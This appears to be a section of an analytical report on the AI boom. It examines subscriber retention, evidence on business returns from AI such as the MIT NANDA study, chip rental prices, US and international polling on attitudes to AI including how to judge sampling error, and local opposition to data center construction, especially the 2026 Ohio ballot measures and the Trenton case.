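These totals don't show how many people cancel. Suppose a service has 100 million subscribers and 10 percent of them leave each month. It needs 10 million new subscribers a month to stay the same size. If only 6 million join, the total will shrink toward 60 million, where monthly cancellations would also be 6 million. Poor retention does little visible harm while many new people are signing up, but it becomes serious once the service has reached most of the people who want it.

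OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people use ChatGPT more often and for more kinds of tasks over time, which is somewhat reassuring. But if those averages include only people who kept using it, they would show growing use even if many others had stopped. The best evidence would come from tracking everyone who subscribed in a particular month, including those who canceled.

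### The claim that 95 percent of companies got nothing

The most famous evidence that businesses might give up on AI is *The GenAI Divide* (2025), by MIT NANDA, a project at the MIT Media Lab. It reported that companies had invested $30 billion to $40 billion in generative AI and that 95 percent of organizations were getting "zero return".

The detailed finding was weaker than this. Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025) reports the researchers' finding that 5 percent of integrated pilots were "extracting millions in value" and that most of the rest had no measurable effect on profit and loss. A pilot that saves ten employees an hour a week could easily be worth its cost without showing up in a large company's accounts.

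The sample was also small. Estrada (2025), whose article in Fortune helped spread the claim, mentioned 150 interviews, but the researchers described interviews at 52 organizations, survey answers from 153 senior leaders and a review of about 300 public AI projects. If the 5 percent came from the interviews, it represents about three organizations. Even if the 52 organizations had been chosen at random, the true figure could plausibly be from 1 to 16 percent.

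The definition of success relied partly on opinion, because a tool counted if users or executives said it had clearly improved productivity or profits. The 5 percent was also a share of all organizations, including those that had never tried a specialized AI tool. About 20 percent had run a pilot and 5 percent had put a tool into use, so roughly one in four organizations that ran a pilot succeeded, which is still poor but much better than one in twenty.

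Failed pilots don't necessarily mean employees have stopped using AI. The Law Gazette describes a corporate lawyer in the study who preferred a $20-a-month consumer product to the $50,000 contract analysis tool her employer had installed. The expensive tool would count as a failure even though she was using AI at work.

The Nasdaq fell about 1.5 percent on August 19, 2025, the day after Estrada's article appeared, and some commentators blamed the study. But OpenAI's chief executive had also just said investors were overexcited about AI, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall the study caused. The index reached a new high the next month.

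### Better evidence on returns

Larger surveys also find that most firms have gained little from AI so far. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Of their firms, 69 percent used AI, but nine in ten executives said it had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

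One reason is that people don't use AI much. The executives used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. If AI lets someone do two hours of work in that time, it saves half an hour, or about 1.25 percent of a 40-hour week. Few managers would notice a gain that small, so many executives who reported no effect could have missed a real one. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 percent over the next three years.

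Other results look better, partly because they include smaller benefits. Benaich cites a 2026 survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which 37 percent of 1,719 respondents credited AI with some positive effect on their organization's earnings. MIT NANDA's 5 percent was for "millions in value", so the two figures don't conflict. But McKinsey's respondents could only estimate AI's effect, because they couldn't observe what earnings would have been without it.

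Most firms need only a small gain to keep paying for AI. At $16.32 a month, it is a bargain if it saves an employee half an hour a week. The firms in the top 1 percent need a much larger gain, because $10,200 a month is about $122,000 a year, as much as many skilled employees earn. AI companies get most of their revenue from these firms, so it depends much more on whether these firms are satisfied than on what the average executive reports. Surveys of typical firms provide very little information about how satisfied the top firms are.

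### Idle chips and scarce memory

If customers needed less AI computing, data center owners would have spare chips, much as telecom companies had unused fiber during the telecom glut. Competition to rent out those chips would push prices down. Outsiders can rarely see how busy a data center is, so the hourly rental price of a chip is a more practical measure.

Rental prices also fall when better chips arrive. Suppose an old chip rents for $3 an hour, and a new one that does twice the work becomes available for $4. Customers will then pay at most $2 for the old chip, even if every chip in the country is busy. In a glut, the price of the new chip should fall too. Short-term rental prices should fall first, since long contracts fix the price for years. But Anthropic was still paying a premium for short-term rentals in the third quarter of 2026.

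AI companies reserve computing before they need it, so a data center could rent out every chip while half of them sit idle. Weak demand would show up sooner in the share of hours that chips are in use than in the share of chips rented.

The memory shortage of 2026 is also evidence against a glut, because companies with plenty of spare servers would have little reason to compete for more memory. But it reflects construction more than use. Builders order memory months before a data center opens, and buyers who fear a shortage often order more than they need. A shortage can therefore outlast the demand that caused it, then end abruptly when buyers cancel the extra orders.

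### Whether organizations set the pace

Capable AI is widely available, but the typical firm has gained little from it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) think this is mainly because people and organizations change slowly. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects on society will depend more on how fast institutions adapt than on how fast AI improves.

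Their example is medicine. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but new drugs still have to go through clinical trials that take years. If the trials stayed the same, discovering candidates ten times as fast would speed up patients' access to new drugs by much less than that. They therefore want researchers to ask which parts of the trials could safely be faster. Narayanan and Kapoor had made a similar case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and the internet.

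The gap between the median firm and the top 1 percent fits this argument, since both can buy the same models. But it could also mean that AI is much better at some kinds of work than others. Engineering teams account for 72 percent of the AI spending that Ramp can assign to a department, and software is unusually easy to test. Kapoor and colleagues themselves see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and how well it does on open-ended tasks, so capability must still be part of the problem.

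The timing of adoption also suggests a larger role for model capability. Ramp noted that the rapid growth of 2025 coincided with a large improvement in the models and faded as the effect of that improvement wore off. Customer service teams' share of AI spending then rose from 0.8 percent in June 2026 to 13.3 percent in October, which suggests that organizations can move quickly once they find a use that works. If organizational change were the main limit everywhere, we would expect slower, steadier growth.

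Still, the argument is a good reason not to treat weak returns as proof that AI has failed. It is less comforting for investors, because if most firms take ten years to reorganize around AI, the chips that companies bought in 2026 will be obsolete long before most of the benefits arrive.

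## Measuring public opinion of AI

Rising use doesn't show that the public approves of AI, because people can use a technology every day and still wish there were less of it. In the United States, approval fell in 2023, during the first year of the boom, but use and spending kept rising for years afterward.

### When American opinion turned

The most useful survey series comes from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization. Since 2021 it has asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports the results.

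| Survey | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 percent | 45 percent | 18 percent |
| December 2022 | 38 percent | 46 percent | 15 percent |
| July–August 2023 | 52 percent | 36 percent | 10 percent |
| August 2024 | 51 percent | 38 percent | 11 percent |
| June 2025 | 50 percent | 38 percent | 10 percent |
| June 2026 | 52 percent | 37 percent | 9 percent |

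The share of people more concerned than excited about AI rose by 14 points between December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, and August 2023, and has hardly changed since. The share who were more excited than concerned fell from 15 to 10 percent and hasn't recovered, which just meets the test for a turn in approval (a fall of five points that lasts a year). The fall looks larger if we start from 2021, but the Pew Research Center (2026) notes that the 2021 question described AI differently. Saying that concern has risen from 37 to 52 percent since 2021 is accurate, but it makes a change that happened three years ago sound recent.

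Other pollsters have found larger recent changes in opinion. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent in 2026. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 percent in April 2025 to 55 percent in March 2026. Much of that rise may have come from people who previously had no opinion, since their share fell from 18 to 11 percent, while the share who expected more good than harm fell only from 38 to 34 percent.

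There was probably a second, smaller shift against AI between 2025 and 2026. Pew's question could easily miss it, because people who were already more concerned than excited would give the same answer after becoming more worried.

### Telling a change from sampling error

Two polls will usually differ a little even if nobody has changed their mind, because they interview different people. This formula gives the smallest change that stands out from that error:

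smallest clear change = 1.96 × √(p1 × (1 − p1)/n1 + p2 × (1 − p2)/n2)

p1 and p2 are the shares of people giving the same answer in each poll, and n1 and n2 are the numbers of people interviewed. The 1.96 means that chance alone would produce a change this large only about one time in 20. With 1,000 people in each poll and shares near 50 percent, the result is 4.4 points.

Real polls need somewhat more than 4.4 points, because pollsters give extra weight to people from groups that answered less often, which makes the results less precise. Pollsters measure this loss of precision with a "design effect". The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a design effect of 1.67 for its survey. Multiplying 4.4 by the square root of 1.67 gives 5.7 points.

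Pew's samples are larger, with 5,023 people in 2025 (Pew Research Center, 2025) and 3,488 in 2026. A change between those surveys would need to be about 2.3 points to be distinguished from sampling noise, so the rise in concern from 50 to 52 percent could be noise. The changes of 8 points in Gallup's polls and 11 points in Quinnipiac's are too large to be noise.

Results for small groups within a poll are much less reliable than results for the full sample. Annenberg's sample of 1,320 adults included only 213 people under 30. If two separate polls each included that many young people, a change between them would need to be about 12 points to be distinguishable from sampling error. Between early spring and summer 2026, the share of under-30s in Annenberg's survey who expected AI to harm the country fell six points, from 53 to 47 percent. That drop is weak evidence that young people are becoming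 more positive about AI, especially since Pew and Gallup found the opposite over longer periods.

Interviewing the same people twice ensures that a change in the results doesn't come from comparing different people. Annenberg did this with 1,241 adults and found that opposition to new data centers in their area rose by 12.5 points in four months, with a margin of error of about ±3.5 points. Over the same period, the share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the United States fell by 1.4 points, well within the margin of error. Since opposition to data centers can rise sharply without a change in people's general view of AI, polls about data centers are a poor substitute for polls about AI.

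Combining results from different pollsters can also create the appearance of a change that never happened. In February 2026, 63 percent of Americans told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). In May, 71 percent told YouGov (2026) that it was moving too fast. In October, 64 percent told the AP-NORC Center the same thing, as reported in Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). Plotted together, these numbers would show an eight-point rise and then a seven-point fall. But YouGov itself got a lower figure only three weeks after its first poll, when it asked a slightly different question. The polls mostly find that nearly two-thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, and they show no trend.

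### What a middle option does

In November 2026, Roser compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*. He included only polls of randomly chosen people and left out polls that anyone can sign up for, which can be badly wrong. One sign-up poll found that 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked a random sample, the figure was 3 percent.

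The Ipsos figures in the table come from a poll for ABC News and the Washington Post. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) describes the poll in more detail.

| Pollster, 2026 | Question | Negative | Positive | Middle answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | Concerned or excited about AI in daily life | 52 percent | 9 percent | 37 percent |
| Gallup, May | More harm or more good | 39 percent | 9 percent | 52 percent |
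| Annenberg, June–July | Effect on the country over ten years | 39 percent | 18 percent | 35 percent |
| Quinnipiac, March | More harm or more good in daily life | 55 percent | 34 percent | Not offered |
| Ipsos, October | Good or bad for society | 57 percent | 42 percent | Not offered |

Roser emphasizes that all five surveys found more negative than positive views. That conclusion seems solid, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the question. Negative answers lead by 43 points in Pew's survey and by 15 in Ipsos's.

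Gallup and Quinnipiac ask similar questions, but only Gallup lets people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good. In Quinnipiac's poll, the negative share is 16 points higher and the positive share is 25 points higher. The comparison is rough because the questions differ in other ways, but it suggests that people who choose the middle answer lean slightly toward AI. If so, Pew's 52 to 9 split makes Americans look more hostile than they are.

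AI's critics feel more strongly than its supporters. In the Ipsos poll, 17 percent called AI extremely bad for society, and 2 percent called it extremely good.

### What people object to

Worry about AI has grown most clearly over jobs, where three pollsters found an increase. The share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 64 to 71 percent in Pew's surveys between 2024 and 2026. It rose from 73 to 79 percent in Gallup's and from 56 to 70 percent in Quinnipiac's, both in about a year.

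Annenberg asked about AI's likely effect in 13 areas, some in early spring and the others in summer.

| Area | Expect a negative effect | Expect a positive effect |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy and data security | 69 percent | 6 percent |
| Children's safety online | 61 percent | 11 percent |
| Jobs | 58 percent | 12 percent |
| Accuracy of online news and information | 51 percent | 12 percent |
| Household utility costs | 38 percent | 14 percent |
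| Medical research | 16 percent | 57 percent |

Most people therefore don't reject AI as a whole. Even the 55 percent in Quinnipiac's poll who expected more harm than good probably include many who want AI to help find new drugs.

Worry about false content has some basis in experience, since 28 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac that they had shared a video and later learned that AI had made it. Electricity bills are people's main concern about data centers. In March 2026, 65 percent opposed an AI data center in their community, and 72 percent of opponents gave electricity costs as a reason. Quinnipiac offered only three reasons (electricity, water and noise), so opponents couldn't choose dislike of AI. A Fox News poll did offer that choice, and *American opposition to AI grows* (Alexander, 2026) reports that far fewer people chose it than chose energy or water.

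Many people also distrust the companies and expect the gains to go to a few. About six in ten told Pew they weren't confident that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. In the Ipsos poll, 54 percent saw a high risk that AI would increase economic inequality. Richer people were more hopeful when Quinnipiac University (2025) asked about the effect of AI on their own lives. Among those with household incomes above $200,000, 60 percent expected more good than harm, compared with 38 percent of all adults.

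Answers to questions about human extinction vary widely with the wording. Roser cites a September poll in which 73 percent of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In October, 33 percent told Ipsos there was a high risk of human extinction. These results are compatible, because people can be concerned about a disaster they think is unlikely.

### Who has changed their mind

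Overall concern in Pew's surveys was the same in 2026 as in 2023 because large changes canceled each other out. The table's party figures for 2026 come from Roser, and the earlier ones come from the Pew Research Center (2025).

| Group | More concerned than excited, 2023 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 42 percent | 55 percent | Up 13 points |
| 30 to 49 | 48 percent | 51 percent | Up 3 points |
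| 50 to 64 | 59 percent | 47 percent | Down 12 points |
| 65 and over | 61 percent | 59 percent | Down 2 points |
| Democrats | 46 percent | 56 percent | Up 10 points |
| Republicans | 59 percent | 49 percent | Down 10 points |

Young adults used to be the age group least worried about AI but are now more worried than people in their fifties. Fear of job losses is a likely reason, since the share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce employment rose from 61 to 73 percent in two years.

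Republicans and Democrats have almost exactly swapped places in their concern about AI. Party loyalty may explain part of this, since voters often follow their party's leaders and a Republican president has promoted AI and called warnings about it a "hoax". It can't explain all of it, because Democrats' concern had already risen by 15 points between 2021 and 2023, under a Democratic president. If party loyalty does matter, opinion could shift again after an election even if the technology doesn't change.

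### How countries differ

Americans are unusually negative about AI. Gallup and Microsoft, which sells AI products, surveyed adults in 37 countries. In 34 of them, more adults felt positive than negative about AI (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). The exceptions were the United States, Egypt and Palestine (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). Britain, Canada, the Netherlands and New Zealand also ranked near the top for worry.

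People in several Asian countries are much less worried about AI than Americans are. In 2025, Pew found that 16 percent of South Koreans and 19 percent of Indians were more concerned than excited, compared with half of Americans, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). These figures don't prove that South Koreans and Indians are enthusiastic, because people could answer that they were equally concerned and excited.

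Views of AI also vary within Asia. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) uses 2024 surveys from 29 countries about job losses, driverless cars and surgery by robots. People in Japan and South Korea were more comfortable than most with the cars and the surgery, while people in the Philippines were the most concerned about all three.

Bautista and colleagues also found that differences between countries explained only 5 to 7 percent of the variation in people's attitudes. The national differences are real, but they are a poor guide to what any one person thinks. Even big gaps between countries explain little of the variation between individuals. If 16 percent of people were worried in one country and 50 percent in another of the same size, knowing which country someone lives in would explain only about 13 percent of the variation.

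Incomes may be part of the reason. A Pew survey of 37 countries found that concern about AI was especially widespread in high-income ones (Silver, Wike and colleagues, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). People in richer countries are more likely to have office jobs that AI could take over, and they may feel they have more to lose.

### Why people use AI more while disliking it

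Use and dislike of AI have both risen during the boom, but mostly at different times. When Pew's measure of concern jumped in 2023, only 18 percent of American adults had ever used ChatGPT. Most people must have formed their first opinion of AI from the news or other people, since they hadn't tried the best-known product. By February 2026, 44 percent used ChatGPT, and concern was about the same as in 2023.

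Americans' use of AI and their pessimism about it both rose in the year to March 2026. Quinnipiac found that the share who used AI to research topics they were curious about rose from 37 to 51 percent, while the share who expected more harm than good rose by 11 points. About 73 percent had used AI for something, and 55 percent expected it to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Those two groups must overlap, so at least 28 percent of adults had used AI and expected it to do more harm than good in their own lives.

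Pressure from employers does not seem to be the main reason for the growth in AI use, because use has not grown much faster at work than at home. In NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), daily use at work rose from 15 to 23 percent between April and November 2025, and daily use for personal activities rose from 14 to 21 percent. Quinnipiac found that use for work or school rose by only three points in a year, far less than use for curiosity. Some people do use AI without choosing to, though. Gottfried and colleagues found that 60 percent of adults read the AI summaries above search results, which many of them probably never asked for.

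Another possibility is that AI helps the person using it but harms everyone else. A student may think AI is ruining education and still use it, because refusing would lower her own grades without changing what her classmates do. Drivers who complain about traffic are in a similar position.

In polls, Americans have been more negative about AI's effect on society than about its effect on themselves. In October, 57 percent of Americans told Ipsos that AI was bad for society, but 50 percent said it was good for them personally. In March, 70 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 30 percent of workers worried that it would make their own job obsolete. Pew found that 30 percent of adults thought chatbots helped their productivity and 5 percent thought chatbots hurt it.

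This evidence is weaker than it looks. People often think their own lives are going better than the country as a whole, so a similar gap might appear for subjects unrelated to AI. It is also unclear from the Ipsos totals how many people hold both opinions. If 57 percent think AI is bad for society and 50 percent think it is good for them, anywhere from 7 to 50 percent of adults could think both.

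A third explanation, that people become more doubtful as they get to know AI, fits poorly with the survey evidence. In Annenberg's summer survey, the people who used AI most were the least negative about it. Among people who hadn't used AI in the past month, 54 percent expected it to harm the country and 9 percent expected it to help. Heavy users were evenly split, with 29 percent expecting harm and 29 percent expecting help. Gault reports that frequent users in Gallup's international study also tended to trust AI more.

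These comparisons can't show whether using AI makes people more doubtful of it, because people who already like AI are more likely to use it. Even if use made everyone more doubtful, the most enthusiastic people could still use it most. But Quinnipiac found that trust in AI's answers barely changed over a year in which many more people tried it, which is hard to explain if using AI usually makes people trust it less. People who feel they know more about AI seem to have stronger opinions in both directions. Those who felt they knew a great deal were more likely than those who knew hardly anything to be very concerned (50 percent against 31) and to be very excited (12 percent against 3).

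The best of the three explanations is that AI benefits the people who use it but harms society. A good way to test this would be to survey new AI users repeatedly about AI's effects on their own lives and on society. If the explanation is right, their view of its effect on their own lives should improve while their view of its effect on society stays the same or gets worse.

### What opinion can predict about buying

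General approval of AI has been a poor guide to sales, probably because approval polls mainly cover AI's effects on society, while people decide whether to pay for it based on how it benefits them. Approval fell in 2023, but ChatGPT has since grown to more than a billion weekly users. Someone who sold AI shares because of Pew's 2023 poll would have missed most of the boom. Public polls also provide almost no information about the plans of the few companies that spend the most on AI.

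Dislike could still limit how many people ever use AI. In Annenberg's survey, 21 percent of adults hadn't used it in the past month, and 54 percent of that group, or about 11 percent of all adults, expected it to harm the country. Even if no one in that 11 percent ever became a customer, most of the market would remain.

Annenberg found that almost-daily use of AI among under-30s fell from 25 to 14 percent between early spring and summer 2026. Growing dislike is an unlikely cause, because people's general view of AI didn't get worse over those months. Still, concern has risen most among under-30s, so they are the group where we would expect to see dislike reduce use first. The end of classes may explain part of the drop, but almost-daily use also fell in every other age group. A survey of the same panel during the school year would show whether the drop lasted.

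Opinion polls are more useful for predicting what people will ask governments to do. In the same Annenberg survey, 68 percent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. A person can do almost nothing about electricity bills by giving up ChatGPT, but can join neighbors in asking the local council to reject a data center. The 12-point rise in opposition to data centers therefore threatens the boom more than the concern of the 52 percent who are more concerned than excited about AI.

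## When opposition stops construction

A data center can fail before it has any customers, because its builder needs permission from people who may never use it. The builder usually needs land with the right zoning, an approved site plan, water and sewer service, a connection to the power grid and often a tax break. City councils, planning commissions, utilities and state regulators each control some of these, and opponents can stop the project by blocking just one.

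A modest change in local politics can stop many more projects when each one needs several approvals. If a project needs five independent approvals and has a 90 percent chance of getting each one, it has a 59 percent chance of getting all five. If the chance of each falls to 80 percent, the chance of getting all five falls to 33 percent. The true effect is probably smaller because real decisions aren't independent. A council that wants a project will often help it get the other approvals.

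Opposition usually starts with neighbors, who fill public meetings and press the council to refuse permission for a data center. The council may then adopt a moratorium, a temporary legal halt, while it writes new rules. Complaints about electricity bills also reach state regulators, who can make data centers pay more for power. Each of these steps adds cost or delay, even if the company eventually builds.

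The cost of a delay depends mostly on whether the company has already bought its chips. With five-year chips and a 10 percent return, as before, the owner needs to earn about 26 cents a year for each dollar invested. If the chips sit in a warehouse for the first year, they have only four useful years left, and the owner must also make up for the year investors went without a return. That raises the required earnings to about 35 cents a year, 32 percent more. A company that hasn't ordered its chips yet loses much less, mainly interest on the land and fees for lawyers and engineers. Opponents can therefore do the most financial damage once construction is well under way, but by then the law usually protects the project.

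### Counting blocked projects

The most widely quoted figures come from Data Center Watch, a research firm that tracks projects local opposition has blocked or delayed in the United States. Its first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, covered two years. The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter* (2026) gives the total for 2025, and Fortune (2026) gives the later counts of opposition groups.

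| Period | Value of projects blocked or delayed | Active opposition groups |
|---|---|---|
| Two years to early 2025 | $64 billion | At least 142 |
| April to June 2025 | $98 billion | |
| All of 2025 | $156 billion | 396 at the end of the year |
| January to March 2026 | $130 billion | 833 |

The periods overlap, so the values can't be added together. The dollar values don't establish the claim in Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* that the latest surge is "a structural shift rather than a cyclical spike". The second quarter of 2025 also set a record, but the other three quarters of that year came to only $58 billion combined, so the total must have dropped sharply afterward. The number of groups is better evidence of a lasting change, because a group that has won one fight can use what it learned in the next, though some of the increase may come from more thorough searching.

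Most of the money in these totals is for delayed projects, which could still go ahead. In the first report, opponents had blocked $18 billion in projects and delayed $46 billion. If the same proportions held in early 2026, opponents blocked about $37 billion of the $130 billion and delayed the rest.

Developers also announce many projects they would never have built. In July 2025, Ohio's utility regulator ordered large new data centers served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85 percent of the power they reserve, even if they use less. Requests to the utility then fell from about 30,000 megawatts to about 13,000. Apparently, the developers behind more than half of the requested power wouldn't commit to paying for it. A tally of blocked projects probably includes some like these, which developers would have dropped even if nobody had objected.

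The tally also tends to grow during a boom. If developers propose twice as many data centers and towns refuse the same proportion as before, the value of refused projects doubles even though public feeling hasn't changed. The proportion of proposals that fail would be a much better indicator, but calculating it requires a complete list of proposals, which nobody seems to have. Molly Bryden of the research group Policy Matters Ohio has complained that her state has no central database of planned projects.

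### From town halls to statehouses

Data Center Watch counted more than 300 state bills on data centers in the first six weeks of 2026. Legislators in 14 states, from both parties, proposed statewide moratoriums, and Maine came within one House vote of becoming the first state to impose one. Most bills fail, so these numbers are better evidence of political interest than of limits on construction.

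New York went further in July 2026, with a one-year pause. This is much more serious for developers than a town's refusal because they can't avoid it by moving to the next county. But it may delay a project by less than a year. A developer who would have waited two years for a power connection anyway loses little time if the utility keeps working on the connection during the pause. If the state extends the pause, or developers expect it to, they will plan their next projects elsewhere.

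In Ohio, opponents proposed a constitutional amendment to ban data centers above 25 megawatts, roughly the average power use of 20,000 American homes. They didn't collect the 413,487 signatures they needed by July 1, and now hope to put the amendment on the ballot in November 2027. Local votes that autumn showed that the failed petition was a poor guide to opinion in the state.

### The vote of November 3

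On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, and the side favoring restrictions won 40 of them. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026) takes these figures from Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of elections. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of 940 people. Voters there rejected extra reviews for industrial projects, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026), but they did not approve a data center.

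Some later counts are higher. The VW Independent's *Data centers go 0-for-21 on the ballot* (2026) reported 47 measures nationwide, of which 44 had gone against data centers, one had gone in favor and two were still uncounted. The counts probably differ because they cover different dates. Ballotpedia also lists six measures from earlier in 2026, all of which went against data centers. Adding them to the 41 makes 47, with 46 against data centers and one in favor, which would match the higher count if both uncounted votes went against data centers. The VW Independent's source, a website called Data Centers on the Ballot, may also have found votes that Ballotpedia missed.

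Opponents won 40 of 41 votes, but the places that voted were not very representative. In September, Ballotpedia found that citizens' petitions had put 31 of 38 measures on the ballot, so most of the votes took place where opponents had already organized. Nearly all of the more than 35,000 cities, towns and townships in the United States held no vote. But a Bowling Green State University poll in October found that 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers, so an ordinary Ohio town would probably have voted for one too, though perhaps not for a permanent ban.

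The measures also differed in legal force. Here are the 50 that Ballotpedia counted for all of 2026, including three due in December.

| Type of measure | Number | What it can stop | What a developer can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans and moratoriums | 24 | New projects above a certain size, or all of them | Wait for a pause to end, build something smaller or move |
| Advisory questions | 10 | Nothing directly | Ask the council for approval anyway |
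| Votes on a specific project | 9 | One site | Propose another site or a different plan |
| Approval and zoning rules | 7 | Projects that don't meet the new conditions | Meet the conditions |

A fifth of the measures therefore had no legal force. Some of the binding ones set conditions without banning construction. In Perry, Ohio, for example, 87 percent of voters backed a rule requiring developers who want tax breaks to give the village financial guarantees. A company that intends to keep its promises could probably accept such a rule.

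Votes can also scare officials into refusing projects that no ballot measure bans. Voters in Piqua, Ohio, banned data centers by two to one and removed three city commissioners, including the mayor, for approving one for Meta. Council members elsewhere may now refuse projects they would have accepted a year ago, and counts of ballot measures won't include those refusals.

### Trenton, Ohio

In spring 2024, Trenton, a city of about 15,000 people in southwestern Ohio, agreed to sell about 140 acres in its industrial park to Prologis, a California developer that planned a data center there for Amazon Web Services. A city official signed a non-disclosure agreement. Most residents heard about the project only when the sale closed in fall 2025, according to WYSU's *Backdoor deal or business as usual?* (2026). The city manager argued that early publicity could have let a competitor buy land and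 build first. That may be true, but the secrecy meant residents had no say until the city had committed.

The campus has four buildings totaling 880,000 square feet. WCPO's *Trenton Planning Commission approves data center site plan in 10-minute meeting* reports 140 promised jobs. The city required an eight-foot bank of earth with trees on top to block noise and light, and Prologis said it would pay for the water and power upgrades. In July 2026 the city agreed to cut the property tax on each new building by 75 percent for 15 years, as WYSU's *Trenton approves 15-year tax abatement for data center* (2026) reports.

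That same week, residents filed a petition to ban data centers above 25 megawatts by amending the city's charter. The board of elections found 336 valid signatures. The council refused to put the amendment to a vote, saying the petition needed 820, a tenth of the city's registered voters. The residents went to the Ohio Supreme Court, which ruled that the petition needed signatures equal to only a tenth of the number of people who voted in the last city election, or 128, according to Court News Ohio's *Trenton Must Place Data-Center-Ban Amendment on Special Election Ballot* (2026).

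Only 1,277 people had voted in that election, so 128 signatures, or 1.6 percent of registered voters, could force a vote on a ban. Opponents could collect that many in a weekend, but their statewide petition needed more than 400,000, which would take a large organization. This difference explains much of why they did so well in towns while the statewide petition failed.

Meanwhile, Trenton was pursuing a second, much larger Amazon campus with 18 buildings, for which it wanted to annex about 600 acres from two neighboring townships. Both townships rejected the annexation in August, according to WYSU's *Madison, St. Clair townships reject Trenton's effort to annex land* (2026). The city withdrew its annexation petition in September, before the vote on the ban.

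The ban, called Issue 17, passed 80 percent to 20. Nissley (2026) reported in *Trenton votes to ban data centers* that it blocked the plan to annex land for the second campus. The ban can't have been the only cause, because the townships had already rejected the plan, but the prospect of losing the vote may have encouraged the city to withdraw.

The first campus will probably go ahead. It was already under construction, and one of the ban's organizers said in July that the amendment wouldn't stop it. But two days after the election, it was still unclear whether the limit applied to that campus, according to *Issue 17 passed in Trenton, but unknowns linger* (Shakur, 2026). *Trenton withdraws request to annex land for data center. What's next?* (Halloran, 2026) explains that Amazon may also try to build the second campus through the townships. Madison Township doesn't control its own zoning,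 so its trustees may find it harder to refuse a data center than an annexation.

The industry lost the vote in Trenton, but four of the 22 planned buildings will probably open, and the other 18 could be built just outside the city limits.

### Other Ohio votes, and the national picture

The result was clearer in Upper Sandusky, a city of fewer than 7,000 people. In June 2026 Smartland Energy proposed a gas power plant that would sell its electricity to a data center next door. In November nearly 77 percent of voters chose to ban data centers in the city. Two days later, Smartland said it respected the outcome and seemed to accept that the project was over. The opponents won, but no tenant had been chosen for the nearly $1 billion data center, so it might not have been built even without the ban.

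Wilmington shows that a project can survive a defeat at the polls. About 80 percent of its voters voted against rezoning four sites for data centers. But Christian (2026) reports in *We don’t want to live here anymore* that by the end of November, Amazon had an approved plan for a campus there, though appeals were pending. The city was considering a 20-year deal to reserve water and sewer capacity for the campus.

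Local opposition has not reduced data center construction nationally. Ohio had about 125 local moratoriums before the election (Rogelberg, 2026, *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*), and more than 200 data centers in operation. Hyperscalers' spending still reached a record in the third quarter of 2026. Local refusals will reduce construction nationally only if companies run out of acceptable sites, and companies can choose from thousands of places.

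Current spending is a weak test, however, because companies got permission for much of this year's construction a year or more ago. Spending can also hide the effect of opposition, because a company that has to buy a more expensive site and build its own power plant spends more for the same computing. The megawatts of new data centers that start operating each year would show a national slowdown more clearly than spending.

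### What the industry offers

Companies have started to offer more to the places where they build. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay enough for electricity that its data centers wouldn't raise other customers' bills, and to stop asking for reductions in local property taxes. The day after the November election, the industry group Infrastructure for America released a "good actor pledge", in which its members promised to be open about their plans, invest in their communities and avoid straining local power and water supplies. Under the proposed deal in Wilmington, Amazon would build water and sewer infrastructure that the city would own (Shakur, 2026, *Wilmington weighs 20-year water and sewer deal for Amazon data center*).

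These concessions cost much less than a long delay. Suppose a data center costs $40 million per megawatt, including chips, and pays 7 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity. Each megawatt then costs about $610,000 a year in electricity and about $10.6 million a year to pay back the investment. If the price of power doubled, the total would rise by between 5 and 6 percent. Leaving the chips idle for a year would raise the yearly investment payback by 32 percent. A company facing that choice should be willing to pay more for power, so higher power prices alone are unlikely to stop much construction.

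It is less clear that concessions win votes. Prologis had promised to pay for upgrades in Trenton, and 80 percent of voters still supported the ban. Smartland planned to build its own power plant in Upper Sandusky and lost almost as badly. Paying for power doesn't make a data center quieter, and a gas plant adds pollution. These two votes aren't a fair test of generous offers, though, because Trenton had just given the developer a large tax cut, and voters could choose only between a ban and no ban.

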